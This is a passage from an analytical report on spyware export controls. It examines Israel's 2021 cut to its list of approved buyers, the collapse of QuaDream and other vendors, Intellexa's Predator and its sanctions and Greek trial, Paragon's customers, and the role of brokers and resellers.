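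Traces on a phone identify the spyware more reliably than its operator, but NSO says it sells only to governments, and all these targets had annoyed the Serbian government. If a Serbian agency was responsible, neither the American listing nor Israel's licensing had ended its access to Pegasus. It may also have had a substitute in NoviSpy, an Android spyware that Amnesty International documented in Serbia in 2024 and that some of the 14 targets had on their phones. In the cases Amnesty described, someone installed NoviSpy while the authorities had the phones. Cutting Serbia off from Pegasus might have left it with a tool that was much harder to use on a rector who kept his phone with him.

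#### Poland

Poland's previous government used Pegasus against its political opponents. On 1 December 2026 Polish prosecutors said they had charged nine people over its use. The next day Prime Minister Donald Tusk, one of the targets, wrote that "the Israeli owner of the Pegasus system had full access" to what the operators had collected. Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek said a former national prosecutor had requested surveillance of the lawyer Roman Giertych and received weekly reports on his private conversations, including some covered by legal privilege.

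NSO has always denied that it can see its customers' data, and it did not respond to Tusk's allegation (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Tusk is a victim and a political rival of the people he accuses, and he offered no technical evidence in his post. Documents from the WhatsApp case offer better evidence for a narrower claim, suggesting that NSO, rather than its customers, operated Pegasus. Amnesty International's analysis of NSO's internal papers found that the company runs the servers that deliver the spyware and relay data, and monitors customers' systems, all of which it could do without reading the stolen messages.

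NSO knew more about its customers' activities than its public statements implied, and it could stop them. This supports the claim that NSO was formally accountable, since a court or ministry could order it to disconnect a customer. But as with Hacking Team, the power to cut off a customer reduces harm only when someone uses it, which weakens the claim that NSO was a responsible vendor. Poland's Pegasus users faced charges because voters replaced the government those users had worked for, and the new government opened the files.

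## What happened when Israel cut its list of approved buyers

After Israel shortened its list of approved buyers in late 2021, most of the country's spyware vendors closed or changed their business. Several governments left off the new list kept using spyware, some of it Israeli. For most of the others, there is no public evidence of whether they did. The cut is the closest thing to an experiment in the history of these controls because it affected dozens of countries at once. But its effects are hard to measure because Israel never published the list and the United States put NSO Group and Candiru on a trade blacklist within weeks of the cut.

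### How Israel licenses spyware

DECA, the defence ministry's export agency, normally requires an Israeli vendor to get a marketing licence before it offers spyware to a foreign agency and an export licence before it delivers. DECA consults the foreign ministry, the army and other bodies on each deal, and Globes reports that the review normally takes about 45 days. Around 2018 the defence ministry began to waive the marketing licence for some products and some countries, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel eases rules on cyber weapons exports despite criticism* (2019).

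Globes reported that Israel shortened the list of countries with this waiver, so a country removed from the list did not formally lose the right to buy. According to a correction in The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries*, vendors could still, with a special permit, sell to countries not on the list. Vendors expected to apply for a permit for each deal with countries such as Mexico and the UAE.

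DECA approved almost nothing outside the list. Executives told Globes that reviews took months, that the agency gave no reasons and that it cancelled some permits before they expired. An industry source told Israel Hayom that the defence ministry also suspended licences for contracts it had already approved. A long delay can put a small vendor out of business, just as a refusal can, because the vendor has to keep paying its programmers' high salaries while it waits.

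The government made exceptions to the list. *Israeli cyberattack co Blue Ocean serves East Asian gov't*, in Globes, reports that Blue Ocean, a Tel Aviv company with about 40 specialists, exists because of an Israeli-approved contract with an East Asian state. Calcalist names the company's main client as Singapore's secret service, and Singapore is not on the published list of 37 approved countries.

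In December 2021 DECA also rewrote the declaration that buyers sign. Forrester (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reported that buyers now had to promise to use the products to prevent terrorism or investigate serious crimes. Criticising the state did not in itself count as either. If a buyer targeted people for their political affiliation, Israel could revoke the licence and the system could be shut down, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel seeks to further tighten guidelines on cyber tech exports* (2021). These terms bind only the governments that Israel still sells to.

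### How well sourced the list is

The figures come from one newspaper report, Orbach's *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (2021), published in Calcalist on 25 November 2021. It named all 37 countries on the new list and said there had been 102 before. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying it does not give details of its export policy. Haaretz's *Headhunters and American Money Are Luring Israeli Hackers to New Cyber Firm* (2023) said that Israel itself had leaked the list, which is plausible if the aim was to reassure Washington.

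The best corroboration is a labour court filing from early 2023 by QuaDream, an Israeli vendor. According to Globes, QuaDream said the regulator had cut the number of permitted countries from 102 to 37 in early 2022. A licensed vendor should know where it may sell. But QuaDream was defending itself against a former employee, so it had a reason to blame the regulator, and it may have taken the figures from the press, where they had appeared more than a year earlier.

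Nobody has published the older list, so the 65 or so countries that were dropped have to be inferred from who had been buying. The new list contains Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, India, a few small European states, and every EU member except Hungary and Poland. India's position is uncertain, because Globes counted it in 2022 among the countries that would need individual permits, and in 2023 among those that DECA had refused.

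### Nemesis and QuaDream

Nemesis, which made phone spyware to compete with NSO's, closed in April 2022, a few months after the shorter list took effect. Senior industry figures told Globes that DECA had refused it licences for South America and Africa, and in other cases had kept postponing its answer until the company could no longer pay its staff. Nemesis had no website, the press had never exposed it, and the United States had not blacklisted it. It is therefore the clearest case of a vendor closing for lack of permits, though all the testimony comes from the industry. One source told Calcalist that the smaller vendors had internal conflicts and had not been very successful anyway.

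QuaDream was a much bigger loss. Its product, Reign, could infect iPhones without any action by the user, and in 2021 the company had at least ten customers. It could not compete with NSO in the EU, so it sold mainly to agencies in Asian, African and Arab countries, most of which were missing from the new list.

QuaDream once had a way round Israeli licensing. Citizen Lab's *Sweet QuaDreams*, which draws on court files from Cyprus, describes a July 2017 agreement under which InReach, a Cypriot company, promoted QuaDream's products outside Israel for 8 per cent of the revenue. That month a QuaDream shareholder who also managed InReach's finances asked a Facebook group for startups to suggest an expert on "indirect" exporting. QuaDream's sale to Saudi Arabia went through InReach, according to Haaretz's *Israel Torpedoed Morocco Spyware Deal* (2023), whereas NSO's Saudi deal had Israel's approval.

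QuaDream accused its partner InReach of withholding QuaDream's share of the money from June 2019 and of opening a secret Swiss bank account to divert customers' payments. It claimed about $6.1 million and persuaded a court in Limassol to freeze InReach's assets. The two later settled for $5 million. By August 2020 the Cypriot office had stopped operating. Haaretz's sources say QuaDream worked under strict Israeli oversight after the dispute and the criticism of its Saudi deal.

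Globes' *NSO rival Quadream in talks with Moroccan gov't*, from August 2021, still described QuaDream as selling through Cyprus without Israeli licences. The ministry replied that the 2007 law covered every export of cyber products from Israel. If Haaretz has the sequence right, QuaDream stopped selling without licences about a year before the licensed route closed.

Over the next two years DECA let QuaDream open talks with at least four non-Western states and then refused to approve the final deals. The largest would have been with Morocco. The company also failed to renew many of its existing contracts. Its staff fell from about 70 to 35, and those who remained worked reduced hours.

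### Exposure or refused permits?

In April 2023 Citizen Lab and Microsoft published reports on QuaDream's spyware. They identified at least five targets, including journalists, opposition politicians and an NGO worker. Citizen Lab also traced a suspected attack that used invisible calendar invitations. QuaDream closed about a week after the reports. An industry source told Calcalist that the report was "the death knell", because the owners wanted to shut down before the United States blacklisted them.

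The decline had started much earlier, however. In a court filing about a month before the reports, QuaDream had already blamed the shorter list for a "severe financial crisis" across the industry and mentioned a deep round of layoffs after a setback in November 2022. Exposure alone had not closed other vendors. The same two organisations exposed Candiru in July 2021, and it survived both that and being added to the Entity List. NSO survived far more publicity, but it had European customers to fall back on. The refused permits probably ruined QuaDream, and the reports determined when it closed.

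Failed products also contributed to QuaDream's closure. Haaretz reports that the company had invested heavily in hacking Android phones and in a new kind of spyware that two sources called "terrifying". Neither reached the market, partly because Israel would not approve their sale. QuaDream might have lasted longer with a working Android product, though it would still have needed buyers.

Other vendors stopped selling spyware but stayed in business. Cognyte shut its phone-hacking subsidiary, Ace Labs, in June 2022, while KELA and Cyberbit turned to defensive work. According to Calcalist's source, 18 companies applied to DECA to market abroad in 2021, and six did in 2022. Some companies may have stopped applying because they expected a refusal, or may have moved their work abroad under another name.

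### Separating the cut from the American listing

Orbach dates the new Israeli list to the beginning of November 2021, when the United States blacklisted NSO and Candiru. Orbach could not establish whether the ministry had known of the American plan. The Record pointed to another possible cause, a secret meeting a week earlier where French and Israeli officials discussed claims that someone had used Pegasus against President Macron.

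Later accounts mostly describe the cut as a response to American pressure. According to Israel Hayom, Israeli officials asked the Americans what would satisfy them and got few concrete answers, so the ministry tightened its own rules, hoping to ease the pressure. By that account, the listing led to the cut. Nobody can separate the cut's effects on NSO and Candiru from the listing's.

Vendors that the United States did not blacklist offer a partial test of whether lost markets or stigma did more damage. All of them suffered from Israeli spyware's bad reputation, but only some depended on countries that were not on Israel's list. Paragon had sold only to democracies from the start, and in April 2023 it had some 200 employees and about fifteen customers, according to Globes. Nemesis and QuaDream, which had sold mainly elsewhere, had closed. That suggests lost markets mattered more. The comparison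 is rough, because Paragon also had prominent investors and a less intrusive product, which copied chat messages but did not switch on the phone's microphone or camera. By October 2023, Haaretz was reporting that Paragon was struggling too.

The listing and Israel's shorter list of approved buyers had opposite effects on QuaDream. According to Globes, the listing gave QuaDream an excellent opportunity to win customers who did not want an Israeli brand tied to a scandal. Some of NSO's customers would probably have moved to QuaDream if Israel had not shortened its list, but governments not on the new list could no longer do so.

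### What happened to the dropped buyers

Most evidence about buyers comes from researchers who scan the internet for servers with a vendor's technical fingerprint and then trace who operates them. Citizen Lab did this for QuaDream's servers between late 2021 and early 2023, starting before the cut took effect. *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries*, from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, applies the same method to Candiru up to June 2025. For Predator, ICIJ's *Predator spyware firm Intellexa resurgent after U.S. sanctions* reports findings from the same Recorded Future researchers.

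| Country not on the list of 37 | Israeli spyware it had used | What is documented after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Pegasus, Candiru, QuaDream | Candiru servers probably still in use in June 2025; Predator also apparently in use |
| UAE | Pegasus, Candiru, QuaDream | QuaDream system traced in the 2021–23 scans; talks with Intellexa in April 2022, outcome unknown |
| Morocco | Pegasus | Two refusals; no later spyware supplier known |
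| Mexico | Pegasus, QuaDream | Army still linked to Pegasus in 2023 |
| Hungary | Pegasus, Candiru, QuaDream | Candiru servers probably still in use in June 2025 |
| Indonesia | Candiru | Candiru servers active until November 2024; Intellexa customer by April 2022 |
| Azerbaijan | Pegasus, Candiru | Candiru servers found, but it is uncertain whether anyone still used them in 2025 |
| Ghana and Uzbekistan | QuaDream; Uzbekistan also Candiru | QuaDream systems traced in the 2021–23 scans; nothing known since |
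| Serbia | Pegasus | Pegasus infection confirmed in 2026, operator unproven |
| Bahrain and Rwanda | Pegasus | Israel stopped approving sales; nothing known since |

Mexico, Hungary, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia kept an Israeli product for at least a year after the cut, and probably for more than three in Hungary and Saudi Arabia. Somebody was probably still supplying those systems with new exploits. The ministry may have let old contracts run or quietly renewed them, or the vendor may have continued without permission, but the server data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The Times of Israel's *Mexico continues to target activists with Israeli-made Pegasus spyware* relays a New York Times report that the Mexican army was Pegasus's longest-running client. Ynetnews' *Despite blowback, Mexico refuses to abandon use of Israeli spy tool* says the New York Times also found that Israel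 had not ordered Mexico to stop.

A government that keeps its old product is not a refused buyer, so it does not count towards S in the earlier formula. The cut from 102 countries to 37 therefore mainly stopped new deals, and it affected existing customers much less than its size implies.

#### Morocco

Morocco's is the best-documented refusal. Haaretz's sources say that NSO could not get permission to renew its Moroccan contract, nor QuaDream to sign a new one. Morocco had started looking for a substitute before the cut. QuaDream's representatives visited its security services in the summer of 2021, days after Le Monde reported that Morocco had used Pegasus to spy in France. Globes noted then that QuaDream's system was cheaper and, as it understood the rules, free of Israeli restrictions. Morocco therefore tried to move to a less supervised vendor, as the displacement view predicts, but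 Israel prevented it.

Israel may have refused because of the quarrel with France rather than because of the list. Either way, no later supplier is publicly known. In *Morocco Denied Using Pegasus. Documents and Insider Accounts Tell a Different Story*, Bautista, Layan and colleagues (2026) interviewed a former agent of Morocco's domestic intelligence service, the DGST. They describe the agency's use of Hacking Team's spyware and, from late 2017, Pegasus, but name no supplier after 2021. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the investigation concentrates on earlier years and its main witness has left the country. An article reposted by Jews for Justice for Palestinians, a British campaign group, argues that Israel has often kept arming governments it claimed to have dropped, and describes the new list as a limit on what Israel is willing to export "openly". It offers no evidence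 of a hidden spyware sale to Morocco.

The agent's account shows what a government falls back on without Pegasus. In 2017 the DGST bought about 50 Samsung phones, infected them with other spyware and got shops to sell them cheaply to protesters. It hid cameras and microphones in the home of the journalist Omar Radi, had people follow his mother and infected internet cafés that its targets used. Pegasus let officers work from their desks, and the Pegasus Project linked Morocco to the selection of nearly 13,000 phone numbers, though some may have been tests and nobody knows how many of the phones were infected. The older methods can ruin a person's life as thoroughly, but each target takes many officers' time. Without Pegasus, such a service could probably watch fewer people, and would find it much harder to watch anyone abroad.

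#### Switching without a refusal

The strongest direct claim of displacement comes from Haaretz, whose sources said Intellexa had won lucrative contracts that Israeli firms had to turn down, but did not name a country. Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web* also suggests that Predator's persistence likely reflects rising demand, especially in countries facing export restrictions. Both claims fit Saudi Arabia and Indonesia, but Globes named both countries as Intellexa customers less than four months after the cut took effect, so they may well have signed before it.

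An experiment also needs a comparison group, here the governments that stayed on the list. Greece was on it, so Israeli vendors could approach its agencies freely, yet Globes names the Greek authorities among Intellexa's customers. Buyers evidently had reasons other than Israeli refusals to choose Predator.

India's reported search for another vendor supports the same conclusion. According to The Wire, the Financial Times reported in March 2023 that Indian officials were looking for an alternative to Pegasus and had $120 million to spend over the next few years. CircleID's *India Seeks Alternatives to NSO Group Spyware Amid Global Snooping Scandals* (2023) relays that they were doing so out of embarrassment, because human rights groups could trace Pegasus on a phone and Apple and WhatsApp were warning the people it had targeted.

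The candidates were Intellexa, QuaDream and Cognyte. QuaDream and Cognyte were Israeli companies that needed the same permits as NSO, so a refusal from DECA would hardly explain why India considered them, whether or not India was really on the list. It is not known which vendor India chose, if any. The Hindu found customs records of an Indian signals intelligence agency importing Cognyte equipment up to January 2023, but that equipment may not have been spyware. If India had bought Intellexa's spyware, Predator, a count of Intellexa's new customers would have included a buyer that left NSO for a product that was harder to trace.

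### Where the engineers went

Reporters have documented moves to Spain in the most detail. Haaretz found that Defense Prime, a company registered in the United States by Israeli expatriates, was offering recruits double Israeli salaries to work in Barcelona and paying for their families to move. It had hired at least four senior hackers: two from Israeli vendors, one from an Israeli-owned company in Singapore and one from an Israeli defence body.

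In December 2024 La Marea's *‘Hackers’ israelíes especializados en ‘software’ espía se trasladan a Barcelona, según ‘Haaretz’* (2024) relayed a further report that a team had left Blue Ocean in Singapore for Barcelona. An industry executive estimated that Israel had about six elite groups of this kind and that half had moved to Spain. The sources are anonymous, but the reports name companies and places, and other evidence supports them. The Catalan newspaper Ara found that two companies with Israeli links, Radiant and Obliviate, were involved in an industry event in Barcelona. The city council and the Catalan police said they had not known about the event.

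Israeli law does little to prevent such moves. A company needs a permit to export an exploit or an attack tool, and Defense Prime would have needed one to buy QuaDream's technology. For years, though, the ministry did not enforce the law against people who took only their skills. "We're not North Korea," a senior industry figure told Haaretz. But founders who relocate have to give up the code they wrote in Israel, which slows them down.

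Engineers also had several reasons to leave Israel. Haaretz and Globes mention pay and the political crisis over the government's plan to weaken the courts, and Israel Hayom's sources mention fear of personal American sanctions. But many stayed, and a local competitor hired almost the whole team behind QuaDream's abandoned products. Former NSO employees founded Radiant in Israel in May 2023, and it built its first zero-click tool within about six months, according to The Jerusalem Post. Radiant says that it works almost exclusively with democracies. As far as is known, Candiru's staff changed employer without leaving the country. As the first part of a $30 million deal, the American firm Integrity Partners moved them to a new company that was not on the Entity List. The second part depended on approval to transfer Candiru's export licences.

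Sources told Globes in April 2023 that Israeli know-how could pass to Singapore and the UAE, "and from there even to China and Iran". The first part of this warning has some support. Globes reported that dozens of specialists were believed to have left in the previous two years for Greece, Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore and the UAE, and that Singapore was helping a group of former Israeli security officials to develop exploits. But Israel itself had approved Blue Ocean's East Asian contract. The Emirati company DarkMatter had also tried to lure Israelis with very high salaries before, and the Israeli and American defence establishments raised the alarm then. None of the reporting describes Israeli spyware know-how reaching China or Iran. The people who predicted that it could wanted DECA to relax its rules.

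Most of the named employers abroad are in the United States, Spain, Italy and Britain, which have their own export controls. The fear that engineers would escape supervision altogether is more plausible for Greece and Cyprus, where Intellexa recruited. Engineers who moved there were still subject to EU licensing rules, but national officials enforced them poorly.

### Has Israel relaxed the rules since?

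By May 2023 the ministry had shown an "initial willingness" to discuss easing sales to friendly countries not on the list, according to Globes, which thought concessions unlikely while relations with the Biden administration remained strained. Haaretz reported that the industry expected looser rules once Benjamin Netanyahu returned to office, because he had earlier used spyware sales to win over foreign governments, but QuaDream still closed.

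In November 2025 Israel's Ministry of Defense announced a wider change in *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025). It planned to greatly expand the list of countries to which companies can market unclassified products without a marketing licence. For a defined group of countries, it also planned to waive the licence for products classified as confidential, which needs legislation. Most products would need one licence instead of two, and DECA would publish its export policy, according to the law firm Herzog's *Winds of Change at the Defense Export Control Agency* (2025). The ministry also promised tougher enforcement. In 2026 prosecutors charged the Israeli company Ability and two of its officials with aggravated smuggling and unlicensed defence marketing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli tech firm indicted over defense export violations*.

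*Israel Streamlines Defence Export Licensing Reform* (2026) reported that a committee of the Israeli parliament approved the first stage of the reform on 3 August 2026. This stage speeds up the processing of marketing licences and prepares for wider exemptions later. These announcements concern defence exports in general and do not mention spyware. The Jerusalem Post expects the reform to help Radiant, whose customers are already mostly Western agencies. Saudi Arabia or Morocco would gain only if the longer list includes them and the waiver covers spyware, and the ministry has not said whether either will happen.

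## Were the vendors that remained worse?

Of the vendors available after 2021, only Intellexa looks worse than NSO Group on most points that outsiders can check. But Intellexa was already selling Predator before the United States and Israel restricted NSO, and several of its harshest buyers were in countries that a European vendor had served earlier. Paragon promised to sell only to democracies and has a better record than Intellexa, but it still supplied agencies that spied on activists. Brokers, resellers and hackers for hire are very hard to hold to account, but they were in business long before the restrictions.

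### Five marks of an accountable vendor

In the earlier formula, replacement raises total harm only if buyers do more harm with their new vendor (h₂) than they would have done with the old one (h₁), and the difference outweighs the harm avoided because other buyers found no replacement. Nobody can measure h₁ or h₂, because most targets never learn that someone infected their phone. Outsiders can at least check whether anyone was able to stop the vendor or its customers. NSO, the best-known supervised vendor, is the baseline.

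| Mark | What outsiders can look for | NSO Group's record |
|---|---|---|
| A licensing office that acts | Refusals, or orders to stop a sale | Israel blocked the renewal of Morocco's contract but approved sales to Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and Rwanda |
| Power to cut off a customer | Customers the vendor has disconnected | NSO reported five disconnections up to 2021, without naming the customers |
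| Visible ownership | Names of the people who control the company | American investors since 2025; before that, several layers of holding companies |
| Courts that victims can use | Judgments against the vendor | WhatsApp won damages and an injunction in the United States |
| Choice of buyers | Agencies it has supplied or turned away | It supplied several governments that spied on their critics |

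This is a low bar, since Israel's supervision did not keep Pegasus off a Belgrade university rector's phone, which Citizen Lab examined in 2026. The marks also leave out product quality, and an unsupervised vendor may do little harm if its exploits seldom work.

### Intellexa was already selling in 2020

Intellexa was founded in 2019, and the US Treasury describes it as a "marketing label" for companies offering spyware and surveillance tools, according to AFP's *US imposes sanctions on spyware group members* (2024). Its founder, Tal Dilian, was then in business in Cyprus, where his use of a black van for surveillance caused a scandal that year, according to Politis' *New Filing in Israel Reignites Greek Wiretapping Case*. Predator was used to spy on more than 90 people in Greece in 2020 and 2021, according to Greek press reports cited by The Record. Citizen Lab first published evidence of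 Predator in Greece in late 2021, according to its *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026). At about that time, the United States blacklisted NSO and Israel shortened its list of approved buyers.

An operator who infected phones in 2020 must already have had a system, trained staff and working exploits. Intellexa was therefore a functioning competitor about a year before the restrictions, so its later presence in many countries is weak evidence that it grew by selling to buyers who had been refused elsewhere.

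The restrictions could still have made Intellexa grow faster. Good evidence would be a government that had used an Israeli vendor, lost it because of the restrictions and only then signed with Intellexa, but nobody has publicly documented one. The most recent known attacks do not provide one either. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026) reports that someone hacked the Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido with Predator in May 2024, and that Amnesty International found an attempt against a human rights lawyer in Pakistan in summer 2025. Neither country was on Israel's list of 37, but there is no public sign that either had lost an Israeli supplier.

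### Five countries and one lenient licence

In July 2023 the US Commerce Department put four of the group's companies on the Entity List. Bromley and Maletta give the companies' locations and, separately, the states that apply the Wassenaar control list. The table combines the two and adds the group's company in Cyprus.

| Country | Company | Does the country apply the control list? |
|---|---|---|
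| Greece | Intellexa S.A. | Yes, as a Wassenaar member |
| Ireland | Intellexa Limited | Yes, as a Wassenaar member |
| Hungary | Cytrox Holdings | Yes, as a Wassenaar member |
| North Macedonia | Cytrox AD | Yes, by its own choice |
| Cyprus | Passitora, formerly WiSpear | Yes, through EU law |

All five countries required licences for spyware, but Intellexa may have benefited from operating in several of them. EU law requires no licence for moving spyware between member states, so Intellexa's Greek, Irish and Hungarian companies could pass Predator to one another. In principle, the group could then choose which country's officials to ask for permission to export it.

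Greece's approval of an export to Madagascar, which its government admitted in December 2022, is the only licensing decision by the five countries that has become public. None of the five is publicly known to have refused an export. Israel approved many bad sales but also blocked some, so Intellexa does worse than NSO on this measure.

Greek agencies may have been customers too. In November 2025 Dilian sued the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, one of Predator's targets, for defamation in Israel. Dilian's court filing became public in July 2026. According to Politis, it states that he sold Predator to the Greek authorities and that the sale was "entirely legal". He denies helping the Greek intelligence service to use it illegally. A government spokesman dismissed the statement as a lawyer's assertions and cited three judicial decisions that had closed the question of state involvement. Dilian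 has a motive to say he sold to the state, because that is easier to defend than a sale to private parties. If he is telling the truth, the state that licensed Intellexa's exports was also using its product, a conflict of interest that Italy also had with Hacking Team.

Outsiders also struggled to see who owned and ran Intellexa, which DFRLab calls "a complex web of holding companies and vendors". Its money also moved through places including the British Virgin Islands, where the Aliada Group is based. ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions* reports that American officials accused Aliada of enabling tens of millions of dollars of transactions. NSO had layers of holding companies too, but journalists and courts could always find its headquarters and chief executive.

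After his conviction in 2026, Dilian said that Intellexa had no "operational access after the delivery of the systems", according to The Press Project's *Prosecutor refuses to reopen Predator wiretapping scandal file*. If so, the company could not see abuse as it happened. But Intellexa's leaked price offer included a year of replacement exploits, so the company could at least have stopped sending them. The trial judge's written decision discusses remote access to the system's log files. If Intellexa's staff had that access, Dilian's account is wrong. Unlike NSO, Intellexa has not published how many customers it has disconnected.

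### Predator's buyers had bought spyware before

ICIJ's list of Intellexa's customers includes the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group whose conduct in the civil war bears the "hallmarks of genocide", according to UN experts. It also includes Egypt's intelligence services and the government of Vietnam, which tried to hack American officials' devices.

Hacking Team had supplied all three countries. It sold to Sudan in 2012, before Italy required export licences for its spyware, but it exported to Egypt and Vietnam in 2015 under Italian supervision. NSO sold to Saudi Arabia with Israel's approval. Intellexa's customers were therefore about as bad as those of the supervised vendors, although the Rapid Support Forces may be worse than any of them.

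Over this period, spyware itself changed more than its buyers did. The best-documented Hacking Team attacks relied on a target opening a file, while Predator used zero-day exploits against up-to-date phones. Egypt could do more with spyware in 2022 than in 2015, but the change of vendor doesn't explain the increase. NSO's product had improved just as much, so a licensed sale of Pegasus would have had a similar effect.

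### Sanctions, and the relief that followed

On 5 March 2024, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced the first financial sanctions, against two people and five companies (*Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium*, 2024). The two people were Dilian and his business partner Sara Hamou, a specialist in setting up offshore companies. In September the Treasury added five more people and Aliada. According to CyberScoop, a senior American official told reporters that the aim was to "deny problematic vendors safe haven across jurisdictions" regardless of "shell games" with companies.

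Predator infected Cândido's phone two months after the first round of sanctions, and the Pakistani case came more than a year after that round. The sanctions clearly did not shut the operation down, but two known victims are too few to tell whether it shrank.

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three of the seven people: Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. Its announcement gave no reason. The Hacker News' *US Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Three* (2025) reports a statement to Reuters that the removal was part of the "normal administrative process". *U.S. Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Executives Previously Linked to the Intellexa Company* (Apostol, 2025) reports the official justification that the three had separated themselves from the consortium.

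Lifting sanctions on people who leave is sensible because it gives others a reason to go, but it works only if officials can tell a real departure from a nominal one. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* quotes an American official's earlier description of the group as an "opaque web of corporate entities, which are designed to avoid accountability". Such a structure makes a departure hard to verify from outside, and the Treasury published no evidence of one. Dilian remained under sanctions.

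### The Greek trial

On 26 February 2026, less than two months after the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Hamou, an Athens misdemeanour court convicted her, Dilian, the former Intellexa executive Felix Bitzios and the businessman Yiannis Lavranos of illegally accessing information systems and violating the privacy of communications. Lavranos owned Krikel, the company that allegedly bought Predator. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) reports that the judge sentenced each of them to 126 years, capped at eight under Greek law for misdemeanours, and suspended the sentences pending appeal. Dilian told ICIJ that the verdict could not be reconciled with the evidence.

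John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said it was the first time an executive of such a company had been convicted and sentenced to prison. To Vima's *Greece Wiretapping Case Appeal Set for December 2026* reports that the appeal is due to begin on 11 December 2026, and that investigators are considering espionage charges and looking at nine possible accomplices. Lawyers supporting the prosecution fear that the legal time limit on some offences will expire first.

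The people who ordered the surveillance have faced no charges. Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials in July 2024. After the trial, the judge sent the evidence back to prosecutors. On 27 April 2026 the Supreme Court prosecutor refused to reopen the file on state agencies, saying the trial had produced nothing that counted as new evidence. Koukakis, whom the intelligence service had also wiretapped, then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026) reports that he accuses Greece of failing to investigate independently. Eight other alleged targets want €7.6 million in damages, and Ntaflos (2026), in *Predator*, gives the hearing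 date as 7 April 2027.

This is slow, but Predator's Greek targets have got further than most people whom European governments spied on with Pegasus. For *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, Rijtano (2026) interviewed victims in Greece, Spain, Poland, Hungary and Italy and found a criminal conviction only in Greece. Officials in Spain and Hungary cited national security and withheld even basic information. A European Parliament committee had recommended an EU fund for victims' legal costs and free examination of their phones. Three years later, a committee member said that neither the European Commission nor the member states had followed up.

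The customers of a licensed Israeli vendor proved harder to bring to court than a vendor with no effective licensing. Location probably explains much of this. Intellexa had a company, staff and victims in Athens, so a judge there had jurisdiction over the company and staff and could hear from the victims. Cândido would find it much harder to bring a case from Angola.

### Paragon and the promise to sell only to democracies

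Paragon, which had sold only to democracies and won a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), is the replacement that American officials wanted.

In 2025 Citizen Lab reported that Paragon's spyware had targeted Italian phone numbers. Italy's intelligence services had used it against Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio, three activists who work with migrants. Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees the services, found the surveillance lawful. The activists dispute the committee's reasons and say the services seriously violated their rights, according to Rijtano.

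Israel's stricter approved list would not have prevented this, because Italy was on it. Greece and Spain were too, so the list included three of the five countries in Rijtano's investigation.

The Italian case is also hard to classify as abuse or legitimate use. If Copasir is right, Paragon's customer obeyed the law and the vendor had no breach to punish, but if the activists are right, the oversight that is supposed to make a democracy a safe customer failed. Paragon's contracts with the Italian agencies ended in 2025, though the two sides publicly disagreed about who ended them. If Paragon did, it gave up a government customer in a rich country within months of the first reports, which Hacking Team never did with a customer of comparable value.

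Paragon kept its American customer after the exposure. ICE was using its product in April 2026, although under President Biden's order the risk of improper use by foreigners counts against a vendor. Officials either judged that Italy's conduct was not improper or gave it little weight. They have not published their assessment.

Paragon is still better than NSO on most measures. An American investment fund bought it, so its ownership is easier to see, and its known customers are less repressive. Its spyware was also less intrusive, and WhatsApp linked about 90 targets to it, compared with about 1,400 for the 2019 Pegasus attack, though the counts come from separate investigations over different periods. An agency that moved from Pegasus to Paragon would probably have done somewhat less harm afterwards, which would put h₂ below h₁.

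### Brokers and resellers

A government that cannot or will not buy from a vendor directly may buy through an intermediary. In March 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* project published a study of intermediaries by Jen Roberts, Sarah Graham and colleagues. They held two online roundtables in November and December 2025, interviewed people individually and collected published cases. The participants, who all spoke anonymously, included senior staff at companies that find software flaws, security researchers, and intermediaries who had connected sellers with governments. The study can help explain how intermediaries work, but it cannot show how many sales they handle.

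Brokers usually buy one component, such as an exploit, and sell it to a vendor, a government or another broker. Resellers sell a whole product, sometimes under a different name, and add training and technical support. Some vendors own resellers, and Intellexa owned several.

#### Two purchases by Bangladesh

In 2018 Bangladesh obtained Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand because Bangladeshi law bans direct trade with Israel. Its use of resellers is therefore no evidence that Israel had refused the sale.

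In 2021 Passitora, Intellexa's Cypriot company, sold surveillance technology to Toru Group, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands, and Toru supplied it to Bangladesh. This is probably the sale of phone-interception equipment that Feldstein and Kot describe, so Bangladesh may not have received spyware. But spyware could be resold the same way. An official who looked only at Passitora's sale would have seen a Swiss customer, and would have learned about Bangladesh only by asking who would use the equipment.

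Roberts told Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, that intermediaries widen sales "despite attempts made by export controls to limit such proliferation". The study has less evidence for this than for the evasion of trade bans. Its main example is InReach, QuaDream's reseller in Cyprus. According to the study, InReach was meant to avoid EU rules, but court files suggest that it helped to avoid Israel's rules instead.

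#### What each resale costs

Participants with experience of the trade said that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 per cent to the price of an exploit. If every broker applies its markup to the price it paid, an exploit that starts at price P costs P × (1 + m)ⁿ after n resales, where m is the markup. For an exploit that starts at $1 million:

| Resales | Price with a 10% markup | Price with a 15% markup |
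|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.10 million | $1.15 million |
| 2 | $1.21 million | $1.32 million |
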